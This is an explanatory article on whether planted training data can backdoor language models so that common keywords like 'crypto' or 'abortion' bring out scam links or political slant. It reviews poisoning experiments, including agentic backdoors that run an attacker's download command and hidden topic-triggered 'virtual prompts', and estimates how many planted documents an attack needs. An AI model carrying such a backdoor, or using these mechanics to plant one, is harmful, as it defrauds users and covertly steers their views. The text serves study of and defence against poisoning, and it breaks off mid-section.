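# Data poisoning that makes language models promote scams or political messages on common keywords

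## What is the worry, and how does planted text change a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of text, most of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to plant text that a model will learn from. Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change what the trained model does. Most experiments on it have used artificial cues to trigger the change. In October 2025, for instance, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two British institutes reported that 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish whenever an invented tag appeared in its prompt.

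Ordinary users never type an invented tag. In the Lemmy thread *Just 250 malicious training documents can poison a 13B parameter model* (2025), the commenter stabby_cicada wondered "whether this technique could be replicated using common terms". In the commenter's examples, a user who mentions "crypto" or "Bitcoin" might get a link to a site that steals cryptocurrency, and a user who mentions "abortion" might get material promoting "crisis pregnancy centers".

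Sites of the first kind trick visitors into giving up their private key, the secret code that controls their coins, and then steal the coins. Crisis pregnancy centers are organisations, many of them Christian, that offer services such as free pregnancy tests and ultrasounds and try to keep people from having abortions. The United States has around 2,500 of them, according to a government estimate cited in NPR's *Why are crisis pregnancy centers saying they can 'rule out' ectopic pregnancy?* (2026). Unlike theft, promoting these centers is a form of advocacy, which is mostly legal and which people disagree about.

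How a planted document would affect a model trained on it is fairly well understood. The commenter thought the hard part would be getting such documents into the training data, and someone else in the thread doubted that big companies still train on raw web text. Both doubts about access are reasonable.

### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

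Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The training program runs through the collected text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable in that context. It measures the error as a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. The loss is about 1.2 when p is 0.3 and about 9.2 when p is 0.0001. The push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is strong for an improbable token and almost zero for one the model already gave a high probability.

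Suppose an attacker publishes pages in which discussions of where to keep cryptocurrency are followed by the name of one fraudulent site, which we treat as a single token for simplicity. If the name was rare in the model's earlier training data, the model assigns it a tiny probability, so training on the first planted pages causes large updates. Each of these pages makes the name slightly more likely after similar text.

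The attack works even though users will never type the attacker's sentences, because similar contexts share weights. Training the model on one passage about storing cryptocurrency also changes its predictions for other text on that subject, including a question somebody asks a year later. This generalisation also makes language models useful, and a developer can't simply switch it off.

Clean data, meaning training text the attacker did not plant, also shifts the model's predictions. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so each honest page that leads to a different name slightly lowers the probability of the attacker's. The prediction loss does not measure truth or good faith, so a token in a scammer's page counts as much as one in an encyclopedia article unless the developer filters or reweights the pages before training.

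A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through later training stages, called post-training. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good answers, using much the same prediction loss as in pretraining but far less text. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable.

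An attacker could target any of these stages. In pretraining, the planted item would be a web page. In instruction tuning, it would be a crypto question with a bad answer in a dataset the developer borrowed. In preference training, it would be a comparison that marks the answer with the scam link as the better one. But if the attacker poisons only web pages, post-training can counteract the attack, since the developer's own examples may teach the model to answer crypto questions properly. Anthropic lists resisting post-training among the difficulties attackers face.

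### The vocabulary, applied to crypto

Researchers use the terms in this field inconsistently. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain that some researchers use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up a small share of the data. Some papers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies only text and the victim does the training. The crypto scammer is a data poisoner, and so has less control than a model poisoner.

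A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and what the model then produces is the payload. In the Lemmy example, the trigger is a mention of crypto and the payload is the link. Crypto is a topic trigger, meaning a common word, name or subject that users bring up unprompted. An invented tag is a rare-string trigger, because it almost never occurs in ordinary text.

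The trigger for a poisoned response can be the word "crypto" or the subject of cryptocurrency. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, which are fixed changes to the text such as an inserted string, from meta-triggers, which depend on a concept or some other feature of the passage. A user who asks about moving some Ethereum without writing "crypto" gets the scam link only if training has tied the payload to the subject rather than the word.

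Their review also covers attacks in which nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use, because the inputs the attacker cares about already trigger the behaviour. They call this an identity trigger. The crypto case is a good example, because the scammer has no access to the victim's chat but the victim supplies the trigger. Anthropic describes backdoors as phrases that bring out behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. Behaviour that appears whenever anyone mentions Bitcoin is not very hidden, so it doesn't quite fit this usual idea of a backdoor.

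The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker planted. It needs a unit, because the share of documents can differ from the share of tokens. If 100 documents in a million are planted, the rate is 0.01% of documents. If those documents are also five times as long as the average document, the rate is about 0.05% of tokens.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. If the finished model gives the scam link in 30 of its answers to 200 questions about crypto, the rate is 15%. A careful experimenter also puts the same questions to a clean model, one trained without the planted text. This comparison is essential for a topic like abortion, because clean models also mention crisis pregnancy centers, favourably or not, and only the difference between the two models is due to the attack. It matters much less for a scam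 link, because a clean model would hardly ever produce that exact address. The experimenter should also ask about unrelated topics, such as cooking and tax law, to check whether the poisoned model still behaves normally on them, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance.

### Four ways a chatbot can come to carry someone's message

Poisoned training data is only one way a link or a slant can reach a model's answer. The gibberish experiment is a clear example of poisoning because the researchers planted the documents and trained the models themselves, so they knew what had caused the change. They also chose a payload that could do little damage, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Poisoning changes the model's weights, so the model would behave the same even if the attacker took every planted page offline after training.

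Planted text can also shape a chatbot's answer through retrieval, without changing the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and the software copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input. TecnoAndroid's *Dark Sourcery, la truffa che inquina i chatbot con falsi contatti* describes a campaign in which scammers spread false customer-support contacts across the web for chatbots to pick up, including a fake helpline for HP printers. Vigilance Security, the firm that reported the campaign, counted at least 374 affected companies, but nobody has independently checked that figure.

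The operator, meaning whoever runs the chatbot, can also add the message, either through standing instructions that users normally don't see or by choosing which documents the model draws on. Reproaction, a group that campaigns against crisis pregnancy centers, has drawn attention to Olive, a chatbot that Choose Life Marketing launched for such centers to use with women considering abortion. A company that wants its own chatbot to discourage abortion can write that into the instructions without poisoning any data.

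Finally, a model can pick up a slant from ordinary data that nobody planted to influence it. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability suspects something like this in *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025). In August 2025, its researchers asked five AI services two questions each about whether a woman can change her mind after taking mifepristone, the first of the two drugs in a medication abortion. Seven of the ten answers included the phone number of a hotline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation that promotes a "reversal" treatment that medical bodies consider unproven. Only two of the ten included any other phone number.

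The group attributes the results to the volume of web pages promoting the treatment. It estimates that more than 500 crisis pregnancy centers promote it on their websites, compared with a handful of pages from medical authorities. That explanation is plausible, but the test covered only ten answers and did not separate what the models had learned from what the services had just looked up. Two of the five services, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, are search products.

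Conservatives have the opposite complaint. MRC Free Speech America (2025) objected that ChatGPT warned users about misleading information from crisis pregnancy centers and recommended Planned Parenthood, the largest American abortion provider, as a source of unbiased advice. Both sides see a slant in answers that nobody is known to have poisoned, and would presumably find it easy to believe that a model had been poisoned.

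All four look alike to the user, since each produces a fluent sentence with a link or a phone number in it. People can therefore quickly settle on the wrong explanation, as happened in November 2024. A cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT to help write a trading bot, and it recommended a fraudulent website that took his private keys. He lost $2,500. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reported a warning about AI poisoning from the founder of the security firm SlowMist. An editor's note in the same article corrected this explanation, because the trader's screenshot showed a list of sources and ChatGPT had apparently found the site through a web search. The site's owner had also registered the domain only two months earlier, which left very little time for a page to enter a training set and affect a released model.

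The best-known real case that resembles the Lemmy commenter's crypto example was probably a failure of retrieval. People have continued to use the word "poisoning" loosely since then. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that researchers suspected "AI poisoning" when ChatGPT recommended copycat shops posing as the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. The researchers described fraudulent pages appearing in recommendations, which could happen through either training data or retrieval.

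Chatbots can give bad links even without an attacker. The brand-protection firm Podqi checked 6,795 chatbot answers about shopping and found references to risky sites in nearly 9% of them, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Of the 718 domains Podqi flagged, 367 were inactive. Chatbots also offered regional stores for brands that have no official shop in the country concerned.

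A deeper reason for the confusion is that one page can influence a chatbot by more than one route. A chatbot may retrieve a planted page today, and a web archive may copy the same page into the training data for next year's model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that text from the pro-Russian Pravda network has already reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. It is also impossible to tell poisoning from ordinary bias by the text alone. When a model learns from a pregnancy center's page, the result is ordinary bias if the center wrote the page to persuade visitors, but poisoning if it published the same words to change the model. Training adjusts the model in the same way in both cases.

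The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, notes that a company can deal with a bad page in retrieval by blocking its domain, though this only works for domains that somebody has identified. Later training can weaken what earlier training put into the weights, so DFRLab goes too far when it argues, as a general rule, that only a full retrain removes harmful content from them.

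Most people lack the access needed to tell these routes apart. An outsider can sometimes turn off a chatbot's web search and ask again. If the scam link disappears, retrieval is the likely cause. If it remains, the cause could be planted text, ordinary text or the operator's instructions. The operator can rule out its own instructions by reading them. To show that particular planted documents caused the behaviour, someone has to train a second model without them and compare the two. This is why the strongest evidence on poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers planted the text themselves.

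## How does a common-word trigger differ from a rare one?

An attacker who wants to promote a crypto scam or a political message about abortion needs a trigger that people often type, whereas most experiments use an invented tag. Using a common word changes who sets off the payload, how many people receive it and how soon somebody notices. It may also change how much text the attacker has to plant, because honest writers produce a great deal of text about cryptocurrency and none about an invented tag.

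### From an invented tag to no trigger at all

Triggers differ in how often they appear in ordinary text. An invented tag doesn't appear at all. A small company's name might appear on a few hundred web pages, and a president's name on millions. A topic such as abortion is broader still, since people write about it in many different words. An attacker could also use no trigger and try to make the model add the same advertisement to every answer, which would still be data poisoning but not a backdoor.

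A rare trigger works only if someone puts it in the model's input. The attacker can type it, but then the payload appears only in the attacker's own conversation. That might be useful if the payload makes the model answer dangerous questions, but it won't scam anyone else. To reach other people, the attacker has to hide the trigger in something the model will read for them. Anthropic gives the example of a website that contains the trigger so that a chatbot breaks down when it retrieves the page. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data and, later, to the victim's input. A common-word trigger removes the second requirement, because victims type the words themselves when they ask about the topic.

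A common-word trigger may also reach many users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in 500 touches on cryptocurrency (both numbers are invented). A crypto trigger would then come up in 20,000 conversations a day, and an attack success rate of 15% would send the scam link to about 3,000 users. A rare string would reach nobody until the attacker got it into a conversation. With a common word, though, the attacker cannot choose which users get the link, and some of them will be journalists, security researchers or the developer's own staff.

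A common-word trigger is much easier to find by testing than a rare one. Developers' standard test questions do not contain an invented tag, so a model with a rare-string backdoor can pass all of them. If the trigger is the topic of crypto, anyone who asks about crypto often enough will see the payload. If a scam link appears in 15% of those answers, a tester who asks three questions has a 61% chance of missing it, but one who asks 50 has a chance of less than one in 3,000. The tester still has to recognise the payload, which is easier with a scam link than with a political slant.

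Clean data also affects common and rare triggers very differently, because it includes thousands of honest pages about where to keep cryptocurrency but none about the invented tag. This difference affects how to interpret the best-known result on poisoning.

### The experiment behind the 250 documents

The figure of 250 documents comes from a large experiment with an invented tag. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged the practice of measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write more. Earlier pretraining experiments had used rates such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a corpus of 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length this team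 used.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. It trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions, and trained every combination three times from different random starting points. Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, then the tag, then a run of random tokens.

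Because the payload was gibberish, the team measured how random the models' text was using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss (−ln p) per token. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the tag at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was noticeably degraded by then.

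The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and worked at every size with 250. In the successful runs, the tag raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The attack worked on the 13-billion-weight model even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

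In Anthropic's charts, the tag had almost no effect on the two largest models until they had trained on somewhere between 100 and 125 planted documents, after which perplexity rose steeply. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have ended just before the attack would have worked, and the threshold of 250 is imprecise because the team tried only three amounts.

Gibberish is also an unusually easy payload. The team chose it partly because it can be measured right after pretraining, whereas many other payloads can be measured only after further training. The model only has to learn to stop writing coherent text after the tag. To insert a scam link, it would have to learn more, because it must produce one exact address in a suitable place inside an otherwise normal answer. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same numbers would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

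### German text, harmful answers and more clean training

Souly and colleagues also tried payloads that leave the text fluent. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original run, adding planted passages that switched from English to German after a made-up three-word phrase. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of planted passages rather than the rate.

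The model processes training text in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. Poison worked less efficiently when a single batch contained a lot of it, and the researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The number of documents the attacker needs is therefore "near-constant" only within a given setup, and it changes with the payload, the batches or the size of the adjustments.

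In one set of runs, some phrases that merely resembled the trigger also made the model write German just after the poisoning, but further clean training soon restricted the effect to the real phrase. That precision suits someone who wants to hide a rare-string backdoor. A crypto scammer, however, wants the payload to spread from "Bitcoin" to "Ethereum" and "digital wallet", and clean training might narrow that spread too.

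The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the German payload, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

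The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. With no poison the rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, so the rate climbs towards 1. By this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so the formula's exact shape means little, but the dependence on dataset size is clearly weak.

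More clean training weakened the backdoors. Once the German payload appeared almost every time, the researchers trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tested only three mixtures, so they did not draw conclusions about what makes a backdoor last. In the Llama experiment, the success rate fell nearly to zero when 100,000 clean examples followed all the poisoned ones.

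The team also imitated how post-training suppresses bad behaviour, by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With at least 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and with 2,000 it fell almost to zero in Pythia. The examples countered the payload without needing to include the trigger, so a developer who guessed the payload could weaken the backdoor without knowing the trigger. However, this procedure was much simpler than the post-training of a commercial model.

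### Does the count hold only because the tag is rare?

The 250-document count may stay constant as the corpus grows because the tag appears nowhere else in it. The planted documents would then be the only examples of what follows the tag, and another 200 billion tokens of clean text would add no counterexamples. A common word also appears in clean text, so the number of counterexamples would grow with the corpus.

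The experiments by Souly and colleagues cannot show whether poisoning depends only on the number of planted documents or also requires them to make up a large share of the text containing the trigger. Every trigger they used was a rare string, and they never varied how often it appeared in clean text. The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but they were presumably the only documents containing the tag in the training data of both the largest and smallest models. Both explanations therefore fit the results for an invented tag equally well, but they could imply very different results for "crypto".

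Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. The largest model's training data had about a billion tokens of clean text between one planted document and the next, compared with about 48 million for the smallest. Training on that text kept changing the model's weights, and the German experiment showed that clean training can weaken a backdoor even when the trigger is absent. Yet the larger corpora didn't erase more of what each planted document taught, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, as the researchers suggest. So the result is still surprising for rare strings, even if it doesn't carry over to common ones.

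An attack can fail even when the attacker writes every document that contains the trigger, as it did in the runs with 100 planted documents. The model also seems to need a minimum amount of training on the trigger.

Ordinary words can act as triggers in instruction tuning, a later stage of training. Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But instruction datasets are far smaller than the web, so even a common word may appear in few clean examples that would counteract the poisoned ones.

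### The sum for a common keyword

A rough calculation shows how far clean documents containing a common keyword might outnumber planted ones in pretraining. The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. If one document in every 1,000 contains the attacker's keyword, there are 260,000 clean documents with it, and 250 planted ones would make up about 0.1% of all documents with the keyword.

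If C clean documents contain a keyword, an attacker has to plant C × s/(1 − s) poisoned documents to make up a share s of all the documents containing it. A 10% share for this keyword would take about 29,000 poisoned documents. The table shows the same calculation for other points in the range, and all the frequencies are assumptions.

| Trigger | Clean documents containing it | Number out of 260 million | Share held by 250 planted documents | Planted documents for a 10% share |
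|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tag | None | 0 | 100% | 1 is more than enough |
| Little-known name | 1 in 10 million | 26 | 91% | 3 |
| Well-known name | 1 in 100,000 | 2,600 | 9% | About 290 |
| Common keyword | 1 in 1,000 | 260,000 | 0.1% | About 29,000 |
| No trigger | All | 260 million | 0.0001% | About 29 million |

The numbers in the last column also grow with the corpus, except in the top row. If the developer used ten times as much text of the same kind, the attacker would need to plant 290,000 documents to reach a 10% share of the common keyword. By this count, larger corpora would protect common words after all, because the attacker would again need to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus.

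This calculation does not predict how many documents an attack would take. No experiment has shown that 10% is the share that matters, and the attack with 100 documents failed even with a share of 100%. Someone who planted three pages about a little-known name would reach a 10% share and quite possibly have no effect.

This calculation may overstate how hard the attack is for common words. A model predicts the next token from the whole passage, and most pages that mention crypto report prices, court cases or celebrities' opinions without recommending a place to keep it. Suppose only one in 200 of the 260,000 clean documents makes such a recommendation. Then there would be 1,300 clean recommendations, and 250 planted ones would be 16% of the total instead of 0.1%.

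The honest recommendations also name different services. If those 1,300 documents were divided evenly among 20 services, each service would have 65. The attacker's site, with 250, would then be the most frequent name even though about five out of six recommendations went elsewhere. In practice a few famous services would probably get most of the honest mentions, so the attacker's site might not be the most frequent.

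A chatbot's question-and-answer format could help or hinder an attacker, because most web pages are not written as replies to a user. A thousand ordinary news articles about Bitcoin may therefore do little to shape what the model says when somebody asks for a wallet, but planted articles may also do little. Post-training examples are closer to a real conversation with a user, and a few of them might outweigh many web pages.

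The calculation also ignores generalisation. A model that has learned from many sources that unfamiliar investment sites are often fraudulent may be slower to learn to recommend one, but a payload learned in one context can also spread to contexts the attacker never wrote about. A political slant can be expressed in many phrasings, so it does not depend on one exact name becoming probable. The figure of 29,000 is therefore best read as a measure of how much the 250-document result leaves uncertain.

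### A trigger that users supply without knowing it

A more recent experiment is closer to the crypto example because the victim's own request contains the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that act on a computer as well as write text. Their payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of web text that included the poison, then turned them into agents with post-training that contained no poison.

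One study compared a rare trigger with a more common one. The rare trigger was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The "ordinary-string" trigger was any file path (the address of a file on a computer) that contained the name "anthropic". Someone whose computer has a folder with that name could type such a path while asking for help, so the attacker would not need access to the machine.

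When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, the ordinary-looking file paths were a far more effective trigger than the rare string. The researchers gave the finished 4-billion-weight agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it produced the harmful command at least once. The success rate was 92.7% with the file paths and 10.5% with the rare string. On a single try, the average rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-try success rate for the file paths also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one.

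Hu and colleagues' results do not show that common triggers work better than rare ones. Their trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, is not a common word and is probably very uncommon in the general web text these models trained on. It is closest to a specialised use of a proper name on the range from invented tag to topic. The trigger is ordinary in that it looks innocent and arises without the attacker's help, but Hu and colleagues did not measure how much clean text competed with it.

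The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, some of which explicitly mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running something was a natural reply. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as searching for files, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. So part of the gap may come from the requests rather than the triggers. A fairer comparison would put both triggers into the same requests.

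It is hard to tell from the control tests how much of the effect depended on the company's name in the path and how much on the kind of request. Clean models never produced the harmful command, which shows that the poison caused it. Poisoned models almost never produced it on ordinary shell tasks without a trigger. But the reported controls do not include the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path.

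The experiment does give good evidence that the largest model learned something broader than a list of fixed strings. After the first stage of post-training, it produced the command for 92.0% of requests with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, and for 92.2% of those with paths that had. A topic trigger would need to generalise more widely, since people can ask about a topic like cryptocurrency in many ways. The poison also had no apparent effect on general ability. At this size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

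The results were much weaker with less poison. A poisoning rate of 0.1% here is about 500,000 planted documents of about 200 tokens each. When the team planted only 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command in any of the five runs, which covered three model sizes with the file paths and two with the rare string. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests. On a single try, the rate was 0.07%.

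Document length explains part of the difference from the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues. At 200 tokens each, 250 documents contain only 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in that experiment. But the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens and still had very little effect. The payload was also more complicated, and the model had to retain it through post-training, which the gibberish models never underwent.

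The runs at low poisoning rates do not show whether the file paths kept their advantage. The only direct comparison with 2,500 documents used the smallest model, where the rare string succeeded 0.1% of the time and the paths never did. The number of documents also did not reliably predict success. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the middle model reached 20.8% and the largest only 0.8%, although the largest had also trained on more clean text. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and runs varied widely even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so the difference may be due to chance.

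### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clean data sometimes helps the attacker, contrary to the assumption behind the dilution sum. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone but were much more effective when mixed with clean examples. They named the effect after the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

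In one experiment, researchers trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an archaic name from a book of 1838. When Michael then asked about unrelated subjects, the models answered like someone from the 19th century at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice asked the same question and got names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to about 72% in one model and 77% in another, while other users still seldom got such answers. An AI judge scored the answers, and the researchers found it lenient, so the size of the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.

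A second experiment used a trait that never appeared in the training text. A model told to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael, none of which contained a German word. A copy of the model trained on those lists still answered in English. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect, so the extra training alone does not explain the switch to German.

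The effect probably occurs because the model learns from clean examples what to associate with the behaviour. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task always occur together, so the model could link the odd answers to either. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the odd answers, which makes the name the better predictor of those answers. Removing the names eliminated the effect. So did replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data, because that data doesn't cover number lists.

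Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple equation for L, the strength of the trait when a user mentions the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The factor q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. For illustration, the researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L then rises from about 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

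None of these clean examples contains the trigger. Michael is one of the most familiar names in English, and the models had surely seen it many times in pretraining, but in the fine-tuning data it appeared only in the poisoned examples. The name therefore worked much like an invented tag. The harmful-request experiment of Souly and colleagues had a similar structure, pairing each harmful request that contained the trigger with one that lacked it and ended in a refusal.

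This suggests that a trigger's frequency in the training dataset may matter more than its frequency in the language. If a developer borrows an instruction dataset with 50,000 examples and only ten concern cryptocurrency, there are very few clean examples on that topic to counteract the poisoned ones. The other 49,990 would not contradict the payload, and some might help confine it to cryptocurrency, where people are less likely to notice it.

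Pretraining data includes clean text that contains a common keyword without the payload. The equation leaves out this text but is easy to extend. The constant c already acts like a number of imaginary examples in which the trigger appears without the trait, so real examples of that kind would add to it. With the same illustrative values, 10,000 of them would reduce L from 76% to 29%, and 100,000 would reduce it to about 4%. Clean examples of the same task with the trigger and an honest answer would weaken the backdoor even more, because they contradict the poison directly. In this simplified picture, clean text about crypto weakens a crypto backdoor, even though clean text about other subjects can sharpen it.

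That is a calculation, not an experimental result. Clarke and colleagues call their equation a simplified hypothesis, and they did not test pretraining. They also found that too much dilution can weaken the attack. With only 500 poisoned examples, the German payload almost disappeared once there were 200,000 clean lists, apparently because most batches then contained no poison. In the pretraining experiments with gibberish, the poison was spread far more thinly but still worked, and nobody has yet convincingly explained the difference.

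A direct test would plant the same documents in several corpora and vary only how often the trigger occurs in the clean text, from never to one document in a thousand. Souly et al., Hu et al. and Clarke et al. either held that frequency fixed or did not measure it. So far, the 250-document figure applies only to rare strings, and the number of documents needed for a common word like "crypto" is unknown.

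## Can planted data slant a model's answers on a political topic?

Researchers have repeatedly slanted language models' answers on political topics by planting examples, usually in fine-tuning data. A few dozen examples were sometimes enough. The trigger was often a topic such as Joe Biden or abortion, so these results are more relevant to the Lemmy commenter's worry than the gibberish experiment is.

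Sentiment steering means making a model's answers on one subject more favourable or more hostile. Experimenters measure it by comparing how often a poisoned model and a clean one give favourable or hostile answers.

### A summariser with a second objective

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) warned of "propaganda-as-a-service" in *Spinning Language Models*. They built models that summarised news articles accurately but favoured a chosen name whenever it appeared. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and this attack steers the model towards those that suit the attacker, whereas earlier backdoors made models give wrong answers, such as mistranslations. When a story described a lion's escape from a South African park, the ordinary model reported the escape. A model with a positive slant called the lion "badass", and one with a negative slant added that a lion had mauled a woman a week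 earlier.

Training a summariser normally involves comparing its output with a human-written summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a second objective. A separate model, trained on Yelp reviews to recognise positive text, scored each summary, and training pushed the summariser towards a higher score when the name appeared. The scoring model takes words as input, but a summariser in training produces only probabilities for words, so the researchers gave the scoring model a blend of all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. Training could then trace a poor score back to the summariser's weights.

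The complete objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, has four parts:

ℓ = α·S(x) + (1 − α)·P(x\*) + (1/c)·[α·S(x\*) + (1 − α)·N(x)]

In the formula, x is an ordinary article and x\* is a copy with the name inserted. S is the error in the summary, P is how far the summary is from positive, and N is how far it is from negative. α balances accuracy against slant. The terms in square brackets keep the summary accurate when the name appears and stop the positive tone from spreading to other articles. The formula divides these terms by c, which was 4 in the summarisation tests, so they count for less.

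The main test used BBC articles, with the word "Bolshevik" as the trigger. The original model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time. The slanted model's summaries were positive 65.3% of the time when the trigger appeared and 40.3% when it did not. A standard measure of word overlap with human summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The slant failed on some articles because no coherent summary of them could be positive.

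The slant was easier to detect on other kinds of text. When the researchers used patents instead of news, the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, presumably because the N term had too strong an effect. Anyone who compared that model with a clean one would have noticed the change, even without knowing the trigger.

Common trigger words worked about as well as rare ones. "Twitter", "Mercedes" and "Michael", all among the 500 most frequent capitalised words in the BBC articles, raised the share of positive summaries by 28 or 29 percentage points. Invented names raised it by 22 to 28 points, and rare words by 9 to 30. However, these results don't show whether clean text about a common word protects that word from poisoning. The researchers added copies of the training articles with the trigger inserted, so even a common name appeared mostly in articles that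 carried the slant.

The attack was also mainly model poisoning, since the attacker ran the training. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a version in which the attacker supplies only data. They had the slanted model write 79,960 summaries, added them to the 204,045 clean ones and trained a fresh model on the mixture. The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 53.7% when the trigger appeared, about half the effect of the direct attack. The planted summaries made up 28% of the data, far more than most outsiders could contribute.

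The attacker needed the second objective because they had no supply of slanted examples. Favourable summaries of articles about a new politician would not exist yet, and writing thousands by hand would be expensive. Within two years chatbots could write them on request, which made the attack much simpler.

### An instruction that nobody typed

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned an assistant so that it answered as if a hidden instruction were attached to every request on a chosen topic. They define the behaviour of the poisoned model M as follows:

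M(x) = the answer to x with p attached, if x is on the topic

M(x) = the answer to x, otherwise

The poisoned model responds as if a hidden instruction had been added to the user's request. This instruction is called a virtual prompt because it never appears in the input. If it calls for a negative view of Biden, a user who requests an analysis of his health care plan gets a hostile one. The trigger is the topic of Biden rather than his name.

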